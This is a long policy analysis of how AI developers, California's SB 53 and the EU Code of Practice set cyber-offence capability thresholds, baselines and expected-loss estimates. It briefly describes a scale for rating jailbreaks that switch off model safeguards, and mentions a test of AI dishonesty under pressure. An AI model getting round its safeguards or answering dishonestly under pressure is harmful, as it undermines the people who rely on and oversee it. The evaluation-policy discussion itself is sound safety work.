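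*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, similarly objects that OpenAI's High level requires "automating", while AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. The text can be read more generously, since OpenAI refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automating. Automation may therefore be only an example, and the state team's lost month of work was certainly a bottleneck. But almost any useful tool removes some bottleneck, so this reading makes the threshold very hard to apply.

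### A borderline model

The Forum observes that companies describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers must therefore judge for themselves how much is too much. It warns that this makes results hard to compare between companies. A hypothetical model with mixed results shows how much depends on that judgment.

The developer runs a week-long trial in which people try to take over a test network. Of 50 help-desk workers with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, 4 succeed. Of another 50 who also have the new model, 13 succeed. Among graduates of a university hacking course, 20 of 50 succeed without the model and 29 of 50 with it. Without human help, the model takes over a fully patched network with multi-factor logins in 2 of 10 attempts. It also finds and exploits two zero-days, both in file-transfer software that many companies use, but none in a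 browser or an operating system.

The model raises the success rate by 18 percentage points in both groups. The help-desk workers' rate more than triples, from 8 to 26 percent, while the graduates' rate rises from 40 to 58 percent, less than one and a half times what it was. A developer that compares ratios will call the first gain significant and perhaps not the second, but it would have to treat them alike if it compared percentage points. The word "significant" doesn't settle which comparison is right. One could also point out that 37 of the 50 help-desk workers still failed.

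The test network fits Meta's examples of best-practice protection, which are full patching and multi-factor logins. But a well-run company also has people watching for intruders, and the Forum notes that simulated networks may leave out these defenders. Meta requires "reliable" exploitation in its second threshold but not in its first, so 2 successes in 10 attempts might meet the first. That rate would certainly be enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hit. If each attempt is on a different network and has an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. An attacker with only one target has a much lower chance of success, because the first failure might alert the defenders.

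The model seems to meet OpenAI's High level, since it automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice, but not Critical, because two flaws in one kind of product are not "many" hardened critical systems. The evidence OpenAI described for Astra included exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, so the company seems willing to infer "many" from a few difficult targets. That is a sensible way to test, but it isn't apparent from the threshold's wording.

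Amazon's threshold concerns finding new vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. The graduates in the trial are close to Amazon's moderately skilled actor, but the trial tested a different task, taking over a network. The two zero-days are better evidence of whether the model crosses the threshold. If the model found them alone, a graduate could presumably have asked it to find them, and the model probably crosses Amazon's threshold as long as file-transfer software is "high-value".

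### Google's "expected harm"

The same results are of almost no use in applying Google's threshold, because it depends on how much harm the uplift would lead to. Google sets its cyber threshold at uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Applying the threshold therefore requires an estimate of damage, although Google doesn't define "severe" with a dollar figure or death toll.

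Google's phrase can mean either additional risk of a severe event or additional expected harm that is itself severe. Suppose that without generative AI, the chance of an attack causing $200 billion in damage, which would count as severe harm in OpenAI's sense, is 1 percent a year, and that a new model raises it to 1.5 percent. The additional expected harm is half a percent of $200 billion, or $1 billion a year. Under the first reading, the model may well cross the threshold. Under the second, $1 billion is far too little, and no increase in the chance of that one attack could be enough, because even certainty would add only $198 billion.

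A large increase in ordinary crime reverses the two answers. An extra 400,000 ransomware attacks at $500,000 each would add $200 billion of harm without any severe event. Google's wording covers this case if it refers to total harm. The first reading of the phrase is more natural for a policy about extreme risks, but the second is closer to the literal words.

Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is better because it specifies "low to medium resourced actors". Version 3.1 also added an earlier warning level for those weapons, but not for cyber, set at harm that is "significant but not severe". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review, a member of the policy institute GovAI criticises Google for never explaining the difference between significant and severe harm. The criticism concerns the weapons thresholds,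 but the cyber threshold also relies on the undefined word "severe".

Google's approach still has some merit. A model that triples novices' success against badly defended targets may do less harm than one that slightly improves an attack on the electricity grid, and only a threshold that takes consequences into account can rank the two correctly. However, no result from a test network can show by itself that a model has crossed such a threshold, because somebody also has to forecast the attacks.

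### Many small gains or one large one

The Forum leaves open how to compare uplift spread across many novices with uplift that lets one actor carry out a large attack. The comparison is difficult partly because both can add the same expected loss. Suppose one model gives each of 20,000 would-be criminals an extra 2 percent chance per year of a successful attack that costs its victim $500,000. That adds an expected 400 attacks and $200 million in losses per year. Another model gives a single state group an extra 2 percent chance per year of a $10 billion attack, which also adds $200 million in expected losses.

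In a trial with 50 people in each group, the novices' gain would amount to one extra success, if it showed up at all, and would not be statistically significant. The gain matters only because so many people have it, but trials measure gain per person. To identify the risk from this model, a developer would have to multiply the trial result by an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. None of the wordings in the table requires this, although Google's "expected harm" would allow it.

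The state group's gain is also 2 percentage points, and most frameworks would not assess it, for the reasons above. So uplift thresholds could miss both models. California's SB 53 would also miss the first model, since each $500,000 attack would ordinarily be a separate incident. The law would cover the second model only if it could carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight.

The two dangers also differ in ways that their equal expected losses don't reflect. The Forum worries that a large enough crowd of novices could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. If the country's incident-response firms can handle only 300 extra cases a year, the last 100 of the 400 victims will wait longer and lose more, and the total will exceed $200 million. The state group's attack would probably lead to a diplomatic or military response, with costs that no insurance figure includes.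 A company could reasonably want separate thresholds for the two cases. Microsoft comes closest to having them, with its two alternatives under Critical.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

A baseline can change even when the model does not. Log4Shell, for example, was a flaw in Log4j, free logging software that a great many servers run. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record one short line of text. If a model had pointed out the flaw to a criminal a month before it became public in December 2021, the criminal could have broken into a great many servers, whereas the same answer today would add nothing to what is publicly known.

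Anthropic uses this example in a draft scale, written with industry partners, for rating jailbreaks, the unusual prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, the company considers finding the flaw before its disclosure a major gain for attackers but finding it now no gain, because scanners and existing models can already find it.

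Capability gain is one of four scores in the scale. The others are how many offensive tasks the jailbreak works for, how much skill it takes to turn the result into an attack, and how easily others could discover the technique. The total gives a rating from CJS-0, for trivia such as a tutorial example of attacking a database, to CJS-4, for cases such as a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. Reviewers can raise the rating when the total seems too low, for instance when the jailbreak exposes a hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it below the calculated score.

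The scale rates jailbreaks rather than models, so it does not replace the old cyber threshold. But it covers more of the five elements, because it accounts for the tasks, the skill required and the baseline. Anthropic applies a similar baseline in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Mitchell, these safeguards treat finding a vulnerability as lower-risk when other models or tools can already find it.

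A model can help someone cause harm without giving them a capability they couldn't have gained elsewhere. A server whose owner never installed the patch is as exposed to Log4Shell as it was in 2021, and a novice who learns the exploit from a model can still take it over. Less of that harm is attributable to the model, because the novice could have learned the exploit elsewhere. Capability gain is therefore the right measure for deciding whether to block an answer, but a poor measure of the overall danger.

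### Open-weight models as the baseline

For a new frontier model, the most important alternative is usually an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't switch it off, and users can remove its safeguards. The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), put the lag between open-weight models and the best models at six to seven months. When Anthropic released Fable, it had predicted that others could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, according to SC Media.

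If the baseline rises as open-weight models improve, this lag limits how much uplift a new model can show. Suppose novices succeed in 5 percent of attempts on some fixed test without AI, and the best models add 3 percentage points every month. If open-weight models are six and a half months behind, a new model will always beat them by about 20 points. A company that sets its threshold at 25 points above the best open-weight model will never cross it, even though novices with the newest model will succeed 77 percent of the time after two years.

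If the lag shrinks to three months, measured uplift falls to 9 points. Dangerous abilities then reach everyone sooner, but the newest closed models appear safer by that measure.

If the best open-weight model would have helped 10 of the 50 help-desk workers get in, the borderline model's uplift is 6 percentage points instead of 18. The smaller figure appears to apply under Amazon's wording and the larger under Google's.

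The word "existing" creates the same ambiguity in OpenAI's High level. Read literally, it means that once one model has removed a bottleneck, a later model can't qualify by removing the same one. But *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that OpenAI deployed its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026 and put later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same level. The company therefore seems to use a fixed baseline that it has never written down.

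Autonomy thresholds avoid some of this, since a model either takes over the network alone or doesn't. But "hardened" will mean something different in 2028, and Meta's second threshold explicitly requires the model to exploit a flaw before defenders can find and patch it. As defenders get better tools, a model will have to work faster to meet that threshold.

### Should the baseline stay fixed?

The best argument for a fixed baseline is that it records accumulated change, so a rise from 5 to 77 percent is visible even if it happens in small steps. A fixed baseline also lets outsiders compare results from year to year. And it removes a bad incentive, because with a moving baseline one careless release lowers the measured uplift of every competitor's next model. California's legislature took a similar position when it refused to let developers excuse a model's output on the grounds that another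 foundation model had already made the information public.

A fixed baseline has practical problems, though. A control group with no generative AI is already hard to arrange because search engines now use it in their answers. If volunteers with 2021 tools attack a network with 2026 patches, most will fail because their tools are outdated, and whatever the group with the model achieves will look like enormous uplift. A developer that freezes the attacker's tools should probably also test against some targets from the same year.

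The more serious objection is that a fixed baseline eventually stops distinguishing between models. Once a typical model gives novices large uplift over the 2021 baseline, so will nearly every later one, including many that are less capable than models anyone can download for free. Restricting such a model would harm its legitimate users, including security teams, and barely hinder criminals. Similarly, a company that still blocked all discussion of Log4Shell because the flaw was secret in November 2021 would protect nobody.

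A framework can use both baselines. A fixed one is suited to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, where the concern is how far attackers' abilities have come, while a current one is suited to deciding which safeguards would still make a difference. Google already does roughly this. For its threshold, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them.

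The second decision could cancel the first. Under Google's framework, a model can cross the threshold and still be released with modest safeguards, on the ground that a rival's equally capable model has few. If the rival reasons the same way, neither has a reason to add protection first. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment, but only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably capable model without comparable safeguards, finds that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Safeguards could still decline gradually under that last condition, because they can be more protective than a rival's and still be very weak, but OpenAI could not simply match the weakest company in the market.

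## How companies and the EU code turn damage into capability tiers

SB 53 sets the amount of damage that makes a risk catastrophic but leaves each large developer to decide which abilities would let a model cause that much damage. The act, which AGORA reproduces, requires the developer to publish a framework describing its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for judging "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The thresholds may have several tiers.

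The act has few rules for converting damage into capability thresholds. A developer doesn't have to publish a calculation, estimate a probability, or justify its initial thresholds, and no state agency has to approve the result. The developer must follow its own framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a developer decides that only a model able to shut down a national power grid by itself could cause $1 billion of damage. A much weaker model might cause as much by corrupting a software update that thousands of companies install. The threshold is too high, but if the developer tests for the grid attack and reports the results accurately, it has probably met this part of the act. California could argue that the developer made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made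 in good faith.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises a different objection, that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Better checks would not help with the power-grid threshold, however, because they would only confirm that the developer had tested for the wrong thing.

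The Frontier Model Forum recommends a fuller method, which starts with the worst outcomes a company can identify, partly from past cases such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988. The company then writes scenarios that specify the attacker, vulnerabilities, stages of the attack and estimated impact. A company that followed this method could compare each estimate with the $1 billion figure before deciding which abilities to test for.

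### OpenAI's three cyber tiers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, to comply with both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It starts with a threshold for harm from a single incident, "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses."

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. If an attack on a hospital network killed 10 patients and seriously injured 60, all 70 would count toward the statute's casualty figure, but only 10 toward OpenAI's. OpenAI probably meant its wording as shorthand, since it gives the figures as an example of "severe harm" and says elsewhere that the framework covers catastrophic risks under SB 53. But anyone who planned tests from the shorthand might neglect attacks that injure far more people than they kill. OpenAI's wording on money may be broader than the statute's, because "losses" could include income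 a victim loses while its systems are down.

OpenAI defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to get started or greatly increasing the impact of their operations. OpenAI took the amounts from California law and most of this definition from the EU Code. The definition omits SB 53's condition that the model act without meaningful human oversight.

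OpenAI describes three tiers. Two of them closely follow levels in its voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, which also briefly describes the harm OpenAI associates with each level.

| Tier | What the model can do | Matching voluntary level | Harm OpenAI associates with that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | None | None stated |
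| 2 | Give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks to scaling their operations | High | A greater volume of existing kinds of attack, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
| 3 | Develop zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems alone, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Critical | Catastrophe caused by actors working alone, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |

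OpenAI doesn't explain why it connects $1 billion with Tier 2. It says that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence and that the tiers incorporate "risk estimates", but it doesn't publish those estimates. Its rationale for the High level comes closest to an explanation, but that rationale concerns a greater volume of existing attacks, which would raise total losses, whereas the $1 billion figure applies to one incident. If Tier 2 models led to 4,000 extra attacks costing $1 million each, the total would be $4 billion, but no single attack would come near $1 billion. The rationale for Critical fits better, because one attack on an industrial system could plausibly cost more than $1 billion.

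Tier 1 raises the opposite problem, because a model can contribute to a loss above the figure without reaching Tier 2. The attackers in the hypothetical $2 billion billing company case might need only a stolen password and well-known ransomware. A model that gave them material technical help with those methods would still be in Tier 1 by OpenAI's description. OpenAI could answer that such an attack isn't "sophisticated", and SB 53 would probably not cover it either, because people directed it.

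The compliance framework introduces the phrase "small organizations", whereas the High level in the voluntary framework doesn't specify who gets the help. OpenAI doesn't define the phrase. A ransomware gang of six would presumably qualify, and six former state hackers might too, because the phrase concerns size and not skill, but a state service would not. If a model only sped up a state team's work on exploits, OpenAI's definition of cyber offence would cover the gain. Neither of the upper tiers clearly would, because the team isn't a small organisation and the model isn't working from a high-level goal alone.

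### The same wording for $1 billion and $200 billion

In OpenAI's voluntary framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its compliance framework uses the same phrase for risks that include a $1 billion loss. The voluntary framework's dollar figure is at least a hundred times higher, yet the two frameworks describe capabilities in nearly the same words. OpenAI says the compliance framework applies relevant parts of the voluntary one to its legal obligations, which explains the shared wording but not why it would suit such different amounts of damage.

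If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the damage amounts, the lower amount should have led to a lower threshold. A model that could help a gang cause a $2 billion loss, but could not help anyone cause a $200 billion one, should cross the legal threshold but not the voluntary one. Because the two thresholds share wording, the model will normally cross both or neither. Either the voluntary threshold is more cautious than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, or the legal threshold is set too high.

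OpenAI can reasonably defend using one capability description for both $1 billion and $200 billion attacks. A model's capability may determine whether an attack succeeds, while the size of the loss depends mostly on who else relies on the victim. The same exploit might cost $5 million when used against one clinic and $5 billion when used against the clinic's software supplier. If so, the larger attack may not require more skill than the smaller one, and a single description is the best anyone can do. But then the dollar figures have no role in setting the tiers, and OpenAI could change $1 billion to $10 billion in its compliance framework without changing any tier.

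The two documents also set different consequences for the tiers they both describe. Under the voluntary framework, OpenAI must have robust safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework doesn't list requirements for each tier. It allows OpenAI to release a model whose remaining risk is "within acceptable levels", without saying what level is acceptable. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act, so the compliance framework has more legal force than the voluntary one, which contains OpenAI's more specific promises.

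### Anthropic moves cyber into its compliance framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* with a tiered system for evaluating cyber offence and other risks. The company kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a separate, voluntary document.

Anthropic's division is almost the reverse of OpenAI's. The thresholds in its voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*. They don't cover cyber offence, so Anthropic's formal cyber tiers appear only in its compliance framework. This gives the tiers more legal weight, because Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy whenever it likes but has to follow the compliance framework and publicly justify any material change to it. In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for this,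 saying that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments as models improved.

The announcement didn't explain how Anthropic's cyber tiers relate to $1 billion of damage or say whether the tiers cover attacks that people direct. They probably do, because Anthropic's list of risks now includes all four of the EU Code's main categories, and one of these, "cyber offence", includes help to human attackers.

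### Three versions of xAI's framework

xAI has changed its approach twice. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) focused on user requests that carried a foreseeable risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, including from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. This applied a damage threshold directly to what users type, with no capability threshold in between. That could work for a request to help shut down a named power station. A request to find flaws in a piece of logging software is much harder to judge, because the loss depends on who runs the software and what the user does next.

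The next version, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), was xAI's first under SB 53. It replaced the company's own figures with the statutory term "Catastrophic Risk" and quoted the full definition in a footnote. It also said xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Both limits concern a model's behaviour, so neither measures what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

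xAI set no limit for cyber, although it listed two relevant tests, a multiple-choice exam and a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Outside assessments had found its models "below the offensive cyber abilities of a human professional", and for that reason xAI relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests. This amounts to a capability threshold at the level of a human professional. But xAI gave no reason to think that a less capable model could not contribute to a $1 billion loss, for example by helping a professional work faster.

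By June 2026 xAI had dropped both the statutory definition and the numerical limits. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models can already provide "meaningful uplift" in finding ways into a network, developing exploits and carrying out campaigns. xAI expects this to help both less sophisticated attackers and state-level groups. This assessment is much more serious than December's, but xAI still sets no cyber threshold. It promises to review "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" without defining any tiers. The sentence containing that promise also appears word for word in OpenAI's May document, which does have tiers.

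It is doubtful that this satisfies SB 53. xAI could argue that the act requires only a description of how it "approaches" defining thresholds, and that it has described a process of testing and expert review. But on that reading, a developer could comply without ever having a threshold. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, found that the newly published and updated frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and xAI's cyber section is a clear example.

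### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta's method is closer to the one the Forum recommends. On April 8, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version of the company's framework, which replaced the wording in the Forum's January list. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and identifies the capabilities each scenario needs.

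In Meta's first cyber outcome, a model makes it much easier or cheaper to carry out an attack causing "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". In the corresponding scenario, attackers break into an organisation with security typical for its kind, perhaps to hold it to ransom, much more cheaply or quickly than they could without frontier AI. Meta lists capabilities that could make this possible, including running a whole intrusion without triggering alarms and creating malware that common security products miss. A model reaches Meta's High threshold if its release could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios.

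Meta gives no figure for "significant". The hypothetical $60 million attack on nine hospitals could well qualify, although it falls far below SB 53's threshold. Meta's scenario now refers to typical security, so the hospitals don't have to be hardened targets. "Financial loss" also plainly includes lost income, which SB 53 may exclude. Meta's wording is therefore broader than the statute's, though its vagueness makes it hard to say by how much.

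The second outcome has a more concrete scenario. The model must find and exploit flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts at least a month to find. Evaluators can measure this, but only in terms of effort. A flaw that takes a month to find in a video player may be much less useful to an attacker than one that takes a week to find in a hospital's login system.

Outsiders can follow the order of Meta's steps but can't check how the company got from one to the next. The scenarios partly repeat the outcomes, so an evaluator still has to judge whether a break-in would lead to significant loss. Meta also withholds the detailed steps of each scenario for security reasons, which is sensible because they would help attackers.

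Gaps like these were common before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest was Anthropic's 34 percent. The criteria also covered safeguards and governance, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a company did a poor job of turning damage into capability tiers.

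### The EU Code's definition and rules

The EU Code of Practice has no dollar figure for damage to convert into capability tiers. Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code, includes the Code's definition of this risk. The definition covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors and "significantly increasing the potential impact" of offensive operations.

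The two parts of the definition tend to apply to different attackers. A help-desk worker who learns to break into a network benefits from lower barriers to entry. A state team that can now build exploits ten times as fast faced no such barrier, but its operations may do more damage. METR therefore suggests that developers may need several tiers, such as one for helping novices and another for helping experts.

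Both parts cover attacks that people direct, which SB 53's cyber clause appears to leave out. The compliance documents mostly follow the Code in this respect. OpenAI's definition refers to malicious actors, and xAI's 2026 framework focuses on models acting "in concert with human actors". Meta's scenarios distinguish high-skill from low-skill attackers and include states and other groups. A company that writes one document for both jurisdictions has good reason to use the broader definition.

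California may not be able to enforce the extra coverage. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and those risks probably exclude these attacks. A company that ignored its promises about such attacks could argue that those promises were never part of the framework the act required. OpenAI would have a harder time arguing this because it declared its whole document to be its framework under the act.

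The Code's rules for tiers are stricter than SB 53's. For each of the four main risks, a signatory must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It must also explain how its thresholds guide decisions about acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

The requirement for a tier that no model has reached is already a problem for OpenAI. Tier 3, the highest in the May document, uses the wording of the Critical level that Astra has reached. If that makes Astra a Tier 3 model, OpenAI needs a fourth tier.

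OpenAI's cyber tiers also fit poorly with the requirement that tiers be measurable. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that may indicate a new tier, but its compliance framework doesn't include them. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also considers expert testing and the quality of the evidence. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That helps protect against underestimating a model's capability, but it doesn't give outsiders a measurement they can repeat.

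### METR's example tier

METR's template shows what a measurable cyber tier might look like, though METR warns that the template isn't its recommendation and that the Code doesn't prescribe these particular tiers. The first tier describes a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. METR turns this description into a test, in which a model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50 percent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

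A model that solved 20 of 40 such challenges would be at the threshold. The developer still has to choose the challenges and estimate how long experts would need to solve them, but nobody has to decide what "substantial" or "meaningful" means.

The conversion loses part of the description because the test result doesn't include cost. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour, so an eight-hour challenge costs $1,200. If the model costs $200 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $400 on average, well below the expert's price. At $900 per attempt, each success costs $1,800, which is more than the expert charges. The model would still meet the 50 percent test but no longer fit the description. A developer could fix this by reporting the cost per success alongside the success rate.

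The link to damage is weaker. METR says that a model at this tier could make destructive attacks more frequent and larger, and could overwhelm defenders. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons specifies more than 100 deaths, but the cyber tier has no damage figure, so the eight-hour mark could correspond to a $10 million loss or a $10 billion one. A challenge modelled on a bakery's website counts the same as one modelled on a national payroll system if both take an expert eight hours.

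METR added a second tier in November 2025, for models that could run sophisticated campaigns lasting several days. The measure is the same except that the challenges would take an expert 40 hours. At this tier, the template calls for background checks on users who want the full cyber capabilities and a presumption against releasing the model's weights. Meta's threshold, a month of work by a team of experts, is much higher, since even one person working full time for a month puts in about 160 hours.

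The best models have very probably passed the first tier already. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm also found that the length of task models could solve this reliably had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, models would reach eight-hour tasks about eight months after those two. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above its earlier trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

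A developer that set its tier at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent would reach the eight-hour mark later with the same models. The institute, known as AISI, uses 80 percent in some of its estimates, and at that rate it put the limit for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at tasks of only 16 minutes.

At the rate Lyptus found, models would go from eight hours to forty in about thirteen months. A developer that adopted METR's two tiers would then have to write a third, because the Code requires at least one tier that the developer's models have not reached.

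## From an attacker's ability to the size of a loss

METR's test gives a success rate on hacking challenges, and SB 53 gives an amount of damage. To get from the first to the second, a developer has to know how many people will attack, how often they will succeed and what each success will cost. For one attacker tier, the expected loss in a year is the product of those three numbers, and the total is the sum over all tiers:

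Expected yearly loss = sum over tiers of (attempts × chance of success × mean loss per success)

An attacker-uplift threshold concerns how far the model raises the middle term. A damage threshold concerns the chance that a single loss exceeds a set amount. The formula leaves out that chance, which depends on how widely losses vary around their mean. If a share q of successful attacks cost more than $1 billion each, and attackers succeed s times in a year, the chance of at least one such loss that year is 1 − (1 − q)^s, provided the losses are independent.

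### An example with invented numbers

Suppose three tiers of attackers (novices, criminals and states) get a new model that changes only their chance of success. All figures here are invented. One in 1,000 successful attacks by criminals and one in 100 by states cost more than $1 billion, while no successful attack by novices costs that much.

| Attacker tier | Attempts per year | Chance of success, without and with the model | Mean loss per success | Expected yearly loss, without and with | Added loss | Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion |
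|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.1%, 1% | $0.2 million | $2 million, $20 million | $18 million | None |
| Criminal groups | 500 | 5%, 10% | $20 million | $500 million, $1 billion | $500 million | 2.5%, 4.9% |
| States | 20 | 50%, 55% | $100 million | $1 billion, $1.1 billion | $100 million | 9.6%, 10.5% |

The novices' success rate rises tenfold, by far the largest relative uplift, but this adds the least loss. The criminals' rate only doubles, yet it adds about 28 times as much loss as the novices' uplift. Criminals and states both gain 5 percentage points, but the criminals' gain adds five times as much loss because they make 25 times as many attempts, though each success does a fifth of the damage.

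Novices account for $18 million of the $618 million in added losses, about 3 percent, so a company that tested only novices would miss the source of the rest. It might still make the right decision, since a model that helps novices this much probably helps other people too, but the trial would provide no evidence that it does.

The tiers rank differently at the $1 billion threshold. States are the most likely source of a loss that large with or without the model, while criminals account for most of the increase. For all tiers together, the yearly chance of such a loss rises from 11.8 percent without the model to 14.8 percent with it. SB 53 sets no probability, so the developer would have to decide whether 3 percentage points are enough to matter.

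### Changing one assumption

Now suppose that one novice success in 1,000 is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and that it costs $10 billion. Everything else stays the same. The mean loss per novice success rises from $0.2 million to $10.2 million. The novices' added loss rises from $18 million to $918 million, more than the other two tiers combined. Their yearly chance of causing a billion-dollar loss with the model rises from zero to 9.5 percent. Novices would have the largest added loss of the three tiers as long as the worm cost more than about $5.4 billion.

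A trial with volunteers would give the same result in both versions, because the novices are no more skilled in the second. The ranking depends on a one-in-1,000 event that no trial of a practical size would include.

The example also unrealistically holds the number of attempts fixed. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. A speedup like that would let a group attack more targets even if its success rate per target stayed the same.

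Safeguards reduce the added loss without changing the model's capability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) splits the chance of completing a step into the chance that the attacker gets access to the model's abilities and the chance of success given that access. If safeguards denied any help to four out of five criminal attempts in the example, the criminals' overall success rate would be 6 percent instead of 10, and the added loss would be $100 million instead of $500 million.

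### SaferAI's nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators, is the most detailed attempt to put real estimates into a formula of this kind. It presents nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to leading states spying on governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

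The chance of success is itself a product. The team broke each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Small gains at each step therefore compound. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works about 3 percent of the time. Raising each step to 60 percent lifts the total to nearly 8 percent. The attack becomes about two and a half times as likely to succeed, but a test of any single step would show only a 20 percent relative gain.

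The researchers first estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. To find out how a model's test scores would change those numbers, they chose Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition challenges, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. For each of several selected tasks, they asked experts to assume that a model could solve everything as hard as that task or easier, and to estimate each factor again, with a range.

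This method takes a lot of work. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, needed 50 estimates from each expert, and nine of the 43 specialists the team approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of yearly losses for each scenario.

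With AI at the level of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario, which counts against the common practice of testing only whether attackers succeed more often. The gains from AI did not vary consistently with attackers' skill, so the models don't clearly support the usual claim that experts gain less from AI. They don't refute it either, because the estimates for the most skilled attackers all came from a language model.

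Those simulated experts are the weakest part of the study. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were sometimes 70 percent lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, which is the ratio between a $1 billion damage threshold and a $100 million one.

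In the two scenarios where expected losses fell, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the language model expressed uncertainty. The original estimates had long upper tails, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which are meant to help experts see where they disagree.

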